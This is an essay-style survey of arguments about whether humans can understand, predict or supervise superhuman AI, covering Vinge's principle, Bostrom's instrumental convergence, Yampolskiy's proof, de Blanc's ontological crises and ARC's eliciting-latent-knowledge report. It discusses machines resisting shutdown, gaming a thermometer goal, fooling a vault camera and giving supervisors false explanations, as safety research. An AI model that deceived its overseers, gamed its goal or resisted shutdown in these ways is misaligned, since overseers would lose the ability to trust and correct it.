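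David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute makes a more sweeping case for a limit in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He argues that because brains use a great deal of energy, natural selection should have given us little more intelligence than we needed to survive on the savanna, and it would be surprising if that were enough to understand all of physical reality. He also argues that we probably lack the abilities needed to understand reality fully because every other species that has ever lived lacked them. This second argument uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *n* failures in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, that is about one in a billion. But before humans appeared, the same rule would have given an equally small chance that the next species could do long division.

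Wolpert's more original argument concerns the form of mathematics. All human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Wolpert suspects that we notice only the part of reality that such strings can express. This would explain why a tool we developed for talking to one another seems able to express the laws of nature, which some writers have considered remarkably lucky.

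Wolpert may be right, but a digital computer would have the same limit. It also works by turning finite strings of symbols into other finite strings, so anything that no finite string can express is beyond the computer too.

Wolpert's comparison with a paramecium, a single-celled organism, is more threatening. A paramecium cannot answer a question about physics or even conceive of asking one. Wolpert wonders whether there are other mental tools, as basic as asking questions, that humans cannot conceive of. He excludes the unprovable statements found in mathematics because people can at least describe them. A computer program might have such a tool, but Wolpert's evidence that any exist comes mostly from the limits of other species.

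### The universality argument

The main argument against an upper limit comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, modelled on a clerk doing sums by hand, that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. The logician Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent definition of calculability by a different method. The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can calculate anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can strictly prove it, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but the other definitions mathematicians proposed cover the same calculations. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine.

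Sullivan used this result on the extropian list in July 1998, writing that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." People who expect machines to think already assume that a computer can do whatever a brain does. He found it slightly incoherent for them to then expect the machine to become something beyond all universal computers. He pictured a superintelligence as bigger and faster than us, but understandable. He conceded that we might run out of memory, and that we might understand its details only after they were obsolete, like an old processor trying to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day.

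The science fiction writer Greg Egan reached a similar view. In Metamagician3000's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that the same is true of minds, and that all beings who have mastered abstract reasoning are on an equal footing. Billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, he says, but we could understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

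In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gave the most confident version of the claim that human reasoning has no upper limit. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He argues that systems often become universal in one jump. An alphabet invented to write down a few words can spell every word in the language, and Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump. If we lack speed or memory, he says, we can build machines that supply them. In his view, claiming that another mind could understand what we never could, even with such help, amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

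### Running a mind by hand

The argument from computation, applied to superhuman machines, has four steps. The machine's mind is a program. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program. So a person can carry out the machine's thinking, and can therefore understand whatever the machine understands.

The premise that the mind is a program is true of any AI that runs on an ordinary computer. The premise about pencil and paper is true only if time and paper are unlimited. The problem is the inference that a person who can carry out the machine's thinking can also understand it.

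A language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce one word or part of a word. That is about two trillion operations. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about 63,000 years to finish them. A reply of five hundred such pieces would take the person about 32 million years.

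Dividing the arithmetic perfectly among all eight billion people alive would shorten the job to a little over four minutes for each piece. But none of them would learn from the sums what the reply was about. If the model was writing in Hungarian, they could all do their share correctly without knowing any Hungarian.

The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle wanted to show that computers do not understand anything. Someone who rejects his conclusion can say that the man, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese, but the man himself still doesn't. A commenter on *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposed that a chimpanzee with infinite time and paper could learn to simulate a human brain by the same method, but doing so would not make the chimpanzee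 understand algebra.

A reader of Egan's interview gave a more everyday example, the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka. Both ran on the same computers, but Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, so it could expect to score roughly ten points for every one that Chessmaster scored. We can infer very little about how good a computer's present program is from what the computer could run in principle.

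People can also understand a process that they could never carry out. Nielsen objected to Sullivan that a quantum computer of modest size might do things that no ordinary computer in the observable universe could imitate. The next day Nielsen gave the example of Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. Nobody could follow every operation in a large calculation, yet Shor invented the method and proved that it works. Nielsen compared this to thermodynamics, which lets engineers understand a gas without tracking its molecules.

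So whether humans can understand a superhuman mind depends little on whether they could repeat everything it does, and much more on whether someone can find an explanation far shorter than the process itself. Shor's method has such an explanation, but the theory of computation gives no reason to think that every process does.

### What pen and paper can add

Defenders of universality have a better argument than the one about running programs by hand. DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, agreed that even an ant's brain is probably a universal computer, but said that what matters is the learning software a brain runs. On this view, humans are universal learners, and the concepts that no human can fully grasp are just too large for working memory, which holds only a few items at once. People can get round that limit with pen and paper or a laptop.

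This is roughly how people learn mathematics. A student works through a long definition on paper, names the concept, and after enough practice handles it as a single item. One commenter on the post about Egan wrote that ink serves as a kind of memory and attention span. Someone who can reliably get from one line of a proof to the next can, in principle, follow a proof of any length.

But whatever is written down still has to make sense to a person. If you wrote down the brightness of every dot in a photograph as a million numbers, you would have no idea whose face it showed. If you shaded the dots on squared paper instead, you might recognise a friend at once, because human brains are very good at recognising faces. Someone who believes in cognitive closure can reply that some patterns can't be arranged in any way that suits a human ability. Wolpert has a similar worry about writing, computers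 and our other aids to thought. They have greatly enlarged the abilities we started with, but he doubts that they have given us any wholly new ones.

Another of DragonGod's critics asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked the same about 80 and 90. If there is no sharp line, the critic argued, the property must come in degrees, and some other mind might have more of it than the cleverest human. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an ability can come in degrees and still have a maximum. Children learn the alphabet gradually, but nobody can spell more words than someone who has mastered it. The objection does show that "humans can understand anything" is probably false of many humans.

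The post about Egan drew a harder objection, that if there is a highest level of general intelligence, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be exactly the level at which our ancestors became able to farm. Deutsch's idea of a jump makes this less surprising, because a computer needs only a few simple operations to be universal, and language might have made both farming and open-ended learning possible. But a system can be universal for one purpose and not another. A reply to DragonGod pointed out that a notation that can write any whole number may still be unable to write a fraction.

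In the follow-up post, *Are Human Brains Universal?*, DragonGod admits to having no rigorous definition of universality, but roughly takes it to mean that a mind can eventually learn any real-world subject that another mind can learn. This definition comes very close to assuming the conclusion. DragonGod also expects a superintelligence to have a far larger working memory and to pursue many lines of thought at once, and allows that it might therefore handle abstractions that humans could not handle in any reasonable time.

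### Understanding with a deadline

Even if humans are universal learners, that may matter little in practice. The reader who compared the two chess programs also pointed out that being able to understand all the thoughts of the physicist Edward Witten, given unlimited time, is of little use to someone whose time is quite limited. A commenter on the later post found it "awfully disingenuous" to call something comprehensible if understanding it would take many times the age of the universe.

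One participant in DragonGod's discussion said it makes no practical difference whether some thought would remain beyond human understanding even after a billion years. Another imagined a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. The lord could probably have learned the recipe in an afternoon, but that would not help him if the stranger was about to blow up his gate.

The unteachability premise sets no time limit on learning, but supervisors usually have a deadline. If a machine's idea takes ten years to learn, a country can train specialists, as it does with brain surgeons. If it takes 63,000 years, being able to learn it in principle doesn't help someone who must decide within days whether to trust the machine. The no-supervision conclusion could therefore be true even if the unteachability premise is false.

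### Naming a thought nobody can have

People who believe that some concepts are closed to human minds have trouble giving an example. If a philosopher could explain such a concept to readers, it would not be closed to them. *Chomsky & Penrose on the Explicable and Inexplicable* objects that Chomsky never says what in particular eludes the mind, only that such things may well exist. It also distinguishes things we will never have the time or luck to find out from formal obstacles such as unprovable statements, but neither is a concept that humans cannot form.

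McGinn can avoid contradicting himself by referring to the property that explains consciousness without claiming to grasp it, much as a detective can talk about the murderer before knowing who it is. But this leaves him with little evidence apart from a long record of failure, and people fail in the same way before they discover something. In 1850 no biologist had the concept of a chemical code that carries heredity, and an observer could easily have concluded that the human mind could never grasp how heredity works.

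De Léon (1995), in *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem*, noted that if we could identify the limits of our minds from within, we could stop working on problems that are permanently out of reach. He also noted that culture and history may restrict the concepts available to us. That makes the limits even harder to identify, because a concept that one society lacks may be easy to learn in another.

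Those who deny closure also have trouble with evidence. *Are Human Brains Universal?* argues that if some problems are forever beyond us, we should at least be able to describe them, because our languages are universal. Someone replying in DragonGod's earlier discussion asked how you would notice that your language could not express a concept if you could not conceive of it. A reader of Egan's interview cited the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could have no good reason to call something a language if we could translate none of it. That is a good argument against a mind whose thoughts are all closed to us, but it allows for a mind with a few such thoughts among many familiar ones.

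Neither side can settle the question by thinking about human minds alone. A machine might provide a better test, because if it used some concept to get results that people could not, people would have a specific concept to try to learn.

### Minds that do not fit on one scale

Much of this dispute assumes that one mind can simply be higher than another, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who described "savant systems", machines that far surpass people at some tasks and do worse than people at others. They call this mixture strange intelligence.

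One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One set of weights could give a machine a score of 3.56, but another, equally reasonable set would give a very different score. An IQ test does not solve this problem, because a good score may go together with other abilities in people, but a language model can get the same score without them.

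Hanson had used the goldfish to question whether understanding follows a single ranking of minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and doubt that such a ranking exists. If they are right, the premise that a mind cannot understand another far above it is incomplete until someone specifies which abilities the comparison covers. A system might be far better than any mathematician at finding proofs but worse than a child at explaining them, and its place on a general scale would not help us judge whether we could learn from it.

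The ranking premise could survive in a narrower form. A machine that did better than people at every task would rank above them however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains, though Wolpert had already noted in 2022 that the list of things people do better was shrinking every year. But even a machine that beat people at everything might be able to explain itself to them.

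Strange intelligence weakens the ranking premise but gives some support to the premise that superhuman thought would differ from ours in kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we find a dog's mind more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's stranger than either. They expect that the stranger a mind is, the more easily we will miss what it is doing. Their example is image-labeling programs, which may label a picture differently after a change too slight for any person to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People can evidently study such features without seeing them, as they study ultraviolet light. But if strangeness is what makes a mind hard to follow, a mediocre machine could be harder to understand than a brilliant one that thinks more like us.

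## Predicting a smarter agent: the argument restated, 2007 to 2019

Yudkowsky had once called it futile to discuss life after the Singularity. By 2007 people were using the term for so many ideas that he wrote a short essay to distinguish them. Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a strong claim. Accelerating Change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extends smooth curves of technical progress into the future. The Intelligence Explosion, which Good proposed and Yudkowsky had by then adopted, holds that minds able to improve minds will set off a chain reaction. He credited the third school, the Event Horizon, to Vinge.

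The core claim of the event-horizon thesis is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the future will then be far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence could know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is "absolutely unpredictable". This is the most extreme form of the prediction premise, and it is closer to what Vinge said in the *Wired* interview than to his view in 2005, when he said only that such a future would be less knowable.

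Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Predicting the technology of 2099 by extending a curve requires foreseeing what superhuman minds will do. So does saying, as Yudkowsky did, that such minds will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits. Vinge's strong claim was that humans cannot foresee what such minds will do, so Yudkowsky could not hold both that claim and his own. Over the next decade he worked out how much of Vinge's claim he could keep.

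### Vinge's principle

Yudkowsky kept the part about exact actions. The example of Deep Blue supports it, because to foresee all of Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play as well as it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to say that when a problem is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

The principle allows more prediction than it seems to. A club player watching a grandmaster can often guess the next move, because when one side takes a queen the other usually takes back. Someone who predicted nine moves in ten could still lose every game because of the tenth. Failing to predict another mind is also not good evidence that it is better. Two equal players cannot predict each other's moves exactly, and a beginner's blunder may surprise a champion. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*,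 allows that a program could surprise us by searching possibilities that people handle badly, even if it were less competent than a person overall.

A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That would take far too long to be useful, but a second copy of the program on a faster computer might do it in time. The page does include the words "without machine aid" when it applies the principle to chess programs. The principle therefore limits only what an unaided person can foresee, and supervisors may have machines to help them.

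In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", if you are too weak a player to tell them apart. Your best guess at the next move would be the same for both, but you would expect Kasparov to win the game. Yudkowsky compared this to a friend driving you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You cannot predict the turns, but you are confident enough of reaching the airport to have bought a plane ticket. You need to know only that your friend wants you to catch the flight and can find the way.

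### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets smarter, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. A thought experiment with two chess machines shows how these are consistent, even though the moves alone determine the outcome of a game.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you give every legal move a probability. White has twenty legal first moves, so if you know nothing about openings, you can give each one 5 per cent. Your probabilities will be well calibrated, because Deep Blue will make one in twenty of the moves you rated at 5 per cent. Now suppose a second machine, RandomBlue, chooses each move at random, using your probabilities. Before any single turn, you would give the same probabilities to both machines' possible moves.

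You should still expect very different games. If a tenth of your probability in a typical position falls on blunders, RandomBlue will blunder about once in ten moves, and its chance of playing forty moves without a blunder is 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 1.5 per cent. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of those blunders because its search can usually identify them. You gave them some probability only because you could not rule out that they were good moves.

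The two machines also call for opposite reactions to a surprise. Suppose you have just captured a knight. You give the obvious recapture a 60 per cent chance and a quiet pawn move on the other side of the board a 1 per cent chance, and the machine moves the pawn. If the machine is RandomBlue, it has randomly picked a move that you had good reason to think poor. You are a knight ahead and can expect to win sooner than you thought. But Deep Blue plays whichever move its search rates most highly, so it must have rated the pawn move above a recapture that you already thought was strong. You have probably missed something, and can expect to lose sooner than you thought.

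So a list of probabilities for the next move leaves out something you know, which is that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their results. Most of what outsiders know about stronger players is of this kind. A reasoner who could work out every consequence of the rules of chess would not need this knowledge, because they would already see which moves were good, so Vingean uncertainty affects only limited minds.

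### How sure of the outcome?

Chess players have a formula for this kind of confidence. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo gives each player a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

With equal ratings, *E* is 0.5. A 400-point advantage gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an 800-point advantage gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Calculating these values requires no knowledge of how the pieces move, and the formula does not yield any single move, however large the rating difference.

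Deep Blue is a poor example of a winner that could be predicted with confidence. It beat Kasparov in 1997 by only 3.5 points to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*, university lecture slides). Under the Elo formula, that score implies an advantage of about 58 rating points, and six games are too few to measure the advantage precisely. An observer before the match had no good reason to feel sure who would win. Moves can be unpredictable while the result is predictable only when one side is much stronger.

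The formula also depends on a record of many earlier games under the same rules, and no such record exists for a contest between humanity and a superhuman machine in politics or war. The general lesson that a more capable agent gets its way more often still applies, but nobody can use the formula to calculate how often.

### When the goal is unknown

A forecaster knows that a chess program is trying to win, but has to find out what other machines' goals are. In 1998, Yudkowsky had expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to discard arbitrary goals anyway. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

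Bostrom denied that this makes prediction hopeless, even when a machine is too complex for humans to analyze fully. If designers can reliably give a machine a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. This is a more careful version of his 1998 case for predicting from values, because he now states the condition that the designers must succeed. If engineers make a machine by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

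Bostrom's last method requires almost no knowledge of the final goal, because some things are useful for nearly any purpose. He called this instrumental convergence. A machine with plans for the future can usually carry them out better if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It also has a reason to keep its present goals, because a later version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Bostrom noted exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust its promises.

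This method works better on more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would serve their purposes. The strong event-horizon claim is the opposite, that foresight fails as intelligence grows. Arbital applies similar reasoning to an alien machine of unknown purpose. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried power efficiently and infer that the designer was capable, without knowing what the designer wanted.

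Such forecasts are rather coarse. They give a reason to expect that a superintelligence would resist being switched off, but they don't indicate whether it would do so by argument, bribery or some method nobody has thought of.

### Games with a ceiling

Vinge's principle fails in tic-tac-toe because a superintelligence would have no better moves to find than a competent human does. Most adults who have played a little know how never to lose, so even a perfect player can only draw against them. A superintelligence might still choose at random among equally good moves, but a competent opponent would draw whichever it chose.

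Intelligence is also little help with some very large problems. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a problem with one hidden solution and nothing nearby to indicate its direction. When guessing a long random password, for example, a nearly correct guess fails just like any other, so even a genius who cannot find another way in has to try the possibilities one by one.

Most problems are unlike either of these. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to us, to the extent that it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies and its known rules don't let us easily rule out particular events. As a practical test, the explainer *What is Vinge's principle?* says that a domain is rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it.

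Chess shows why the definition has two parts. No person can search the game fully, so its best moves can surprise us. But if the rules are unbreakable and nothing exists outside the board, the worst that can happen is a loss. LessWrong's *Logical game* therefore does not count this idealised "logical chess" as rich. Real chess takes place in a room, where a player could bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces when the opponent looks away.

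A novice facing a modern chess program cannot imagine its strategies but can safely assume it won't knock the board over, because the program has no means to act outside the game. A supervisor can rule out far less when a machine can send messages or write software, although some limits remain. For instance, given what is known about chemistry, it is reasonable to believe that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

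### The sketch of an air conditioner

Yudkowsky called an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. The novice's chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world. The definition is still about prediction, so it leaves open whether the novice could follow the program's strategy once someone had explained it.

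*Strong* cognitive uncontainability is closer to Vinge's original claim. The agent knows facts that we don't, and uses them in strategies that we would not recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cold river water and run it over the surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would not know that it was a good solution.

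This person lacks a few facts. A liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates and releases that heat when a pump compresses the vapour back into liquid. An air conditioner repeatedly does the first indoors and the second outdoors. People in hot countries had long kept water cool in unglazed jars, which let some of it seep through the clay and evaporate, so an eleventh-century householder might already have half the idea. A patient visitor could probably teach the other half in a few days. Building the machine would take much longer, but the householder only has to judge whether it would work.

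Yudkowsky concedes as much, since his description does not allow the visitor to explain. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes with approval another Arbital argument, that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would do "even though all parties involved were biological Homo sapiens". That is a good reason to expect surprises from a superhuman mind, which would have more than a few centuries' advantage in knowledge. But it counts against the unteachability premise, because the brains were of the same kind, and a child from the tenth century, brought up in the twentieth, could have become a refrigeration engineer. To support cognitive closure, the example would need a householder who still could not understand the sketch after years of good teaching.

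The example is more worrying for supervision. A householder who must approve the sketch as it stands cannot tell it from a sketch of a machine that would burn the house down. They could ask for an explanation, but a visitor who meant harm could invent one. They could also run the machine and feel the cold air, which is a good test when failure would do little damage. Some plans cannot be tested this way, and a supervisor would then depend on the honesty of whoever explained the plan, even though they could learn every fact involved.

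### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity with three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity, can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence, which corresponds to strong superhumanity, is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* puts it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, compares the three to a baker who bakes cakes faster, bakes more of them, or bakes better ones.

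The computer scientist Wilks (2019) objected that speed alone cannot be enough, because very fast calculating machines have existed for decades. The objection does not apply to Bostrom's definition, which requires a speed superintelligence to do everything a human mind can do, something a pocket calculator cannot do at any speed.

Vinge's distinction had no separate place for the collective form, although one of the routes to superhumanity he listed was a network and its users together becoming an intelligent entity. Treating the collective form separately is useful because a collective could be hard to supervise even if every member thought ordinary thoughts. A million competent clerks produce more paper in a morning than an inspector can read in a lifetime. The inspector's difficulty is the volume, which sampling or hiring more inspectors can partly overcome.

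Only quality superintelligence could differ from human minds in kind, as the cognitive gap argument requires. Bostrom explained it partly by comparing humans with other animals, and partly by comparing people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. The second comparison is much better, because both groups have language and can be taught. People who cannot recognise a tune can still learn to read a score and check, note by note, whether a melody keeps to a given key, though they will be slow and will miss what makes it beautiful. If quality superintelligence is like that, humans would lack some of its abilities but could check part of its work.

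Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could accomplish the same things. For example, a fast human-level mind could use its extra time to design a better one. This conflicts with Vinge's example of a dog that gains nothing from a thousand years of thought. Bostrom's claim is of limited help to the supervisor, because a mind can build a cleverer successor without understanding what the successor thinks.

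### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove Vinge's principle formally. He defined unpredictability as our inability to foresee "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its final goals, even when we know what those goals are. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But this is impossible, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

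The doubtful step is inferring that anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart. If a superintelligence published its plans each week and always kept to them, anyone who read them could predict its decisions, and make the same ones by copying, without becoming any smarter. The proof works if the predictor has to produce the decisions unaided, but it then establishes roughly what Arbital's version of the principle already did. It also needs the word "consistently", because some decisions are easy to predict. Anyone can predict how a superintelligence would answer two plus two if it wanted to answer correctly.

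Yampolskiy acknowledged that the proof does not rule out predictions better than chance, and he quoted at length from the objections that Bostrom and Nielsen had made to Vinge in 1998. He also distinguished unpredictability from incomprehensibility, so even a flawless proof of unpredictability would not affect the foreign-concepts and unteachability premises.

He suggested as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because its moves are as hard to foresee as Deep Blue's even though it is a far weaker player.

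Yampolskiy supported his case with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever behave in some particular way. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and programmers regularly prove things about programs they have written with proof in mind. Whether anyone could do so for a superintelligence is an open question that the theorem does little to answer.

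Yampolskiy concluded from this that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That does not follow from the proof, because safety depends on ruling out bad results, and he agreed that people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. He made a better argument about the steps themselves, writing that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects.

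Vingean uncertainty, in which we can predict a smarter agent's goal but not its actions, offers limited comfort because the agent may do harm on the way to that goal. A passenger being driven to the airport by a friend feels safe without knowing the route because the friend also cares about pedestrians and the speed limit. If the driver cared only about the flight, the passenger could predict the destination just as well but would have less reason to feel safe. Predicting the result is enough in chess, where nothing else matters, but elsewhere a forecaster who knows a machine's goal also has to know what the machine would damage to reach it.

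## The gap as a technical problem of translation, 2011 to 2022

We can predict a machine's behavior from its goal only while the goal keeps its meaning. Programmers have to write the goal in terms of the machine's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world, and a machine that learns may replace its ontology with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found, asked what would then happen to the goal.

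De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a steady temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. Later the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not sharply defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent now predicts the world better but can't tell which outcomes meet its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan anything.

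Physicists made the same switch and could still tell a warm room from a cold one, because they had worked out how the new theory reproduces the old idea of temperature. Somebody has to work out a similar correspondence for the machine. De Blanc pointed out that programmers can assign values by hand only in an ontology they understand, and they may not understand one that a machine has learned from experience. The premise that superhuman minds would use foreign concepts thus becomes the more definite question of whether anyone can find, among the things a machine represents, what corresponds to the human idea of temperature.

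Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the theory changes. But an agent that only has to make a thermometer read 20 degrees can put the thermometer in a cup of lukewarm water. De Blanc rejected this solution because builders care about the outside world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for it.

### Five squares instead of four

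De Blanc tried his method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is a row of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The method leaves the old goal as it is and builds a map from the new squares to the old ones. For each new square *s*, the map gives a probability *φ*(*t* | *s*) that it corresponds to old square *t*. The value of a new square is then an average of old values:

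*U*new(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*t* | *s*) × *U*old(*t*), summed over the old squares *t*.

De Blanc's program looked for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that would let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best maps it found matched the two ends correctly, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. They split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would want.

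Suppose the original goal had been to stand in the second square from the left. The same map gives the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Whether that is right depends on what the programmer meant. If they wanted the agent one step from the left end, the middle square is worth nothing. If they wanted it two steps from the right end, only the middle square is correct. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the four-square corridor, so the programmer never had to choose between them. Even when both models are tiny and fully understood, the old goal may not determine the new one.

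De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He hoped mainly to get others to work on the problem.

### The diamond in the vault

Ten years later, in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) reformulated the problem to fit the neural networks of the time. They credited de Blanc with the first write-up they knew of.

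In the story, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI includes a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a series of actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of the series it considers are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

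To predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the picture and the theft somewhere in its internal activity. People would only need an answer to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", which involves no unfamiliar concepts, and they could understand the answer without knowing how the trick worked. They would fail if nobody could extract that plain fact from the machine's model, whereas in Vinge's comparisons humans fail because they cannot understand the machine's ideas.

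So the engineers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on scenes simple enough that people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes people cannot judge.

Christiano and colleagues assumed for simplicity that humans and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. A human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. Translating between these two nets is easy, because one can find the point that contains diamond and check whether it lies inside the vault. A reporter that works this way is a *direct translator*. A *human simulator*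 instead works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and reports that.

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief fakes the camera picture perfectly | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

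People can correctly label the scene with the clumsy thief, but not the one with the perfect fake. The training examples therefore contain only scenes on which both reporters give the same answers, so both get the same score. If the labelers occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes. De Blanc's method has a similar weakness. As Christiano and colleagues noted, the map that best preserves human predictions matches a world with a faked picture to the ordinary world that the picture shows.

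### Better labels and simpler reporters

The report proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't check. The operator's label then penalizes a reporter that imitates this observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. The second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics no human knows.

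The builder next proposes that AI assistants teach people the physics. The breaker replies that training a network may produce knowledge with far fewer resources than any process people can follow. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins, and a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train. This is a more modest and more plausible version of the unteachability premise, in which people could learn everything the machine has learned, but teaching them might take more resources than building the machine.

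The machine's model may contain no variable for a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it would have excellent predictions of the footage but, as in de Blanc's crisis, no obvious way to ask about the things they care about.

The builder can also favour simple reporters, which helps if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the machine's model gets larger and less like ours, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the mismatch between the two ontologies is big enough, the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two. An argument on paper cannot settle whether the mismatch is that big.

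ARC then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator can ignore most of that state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of randomness to choose among stories a viewer would find believable.

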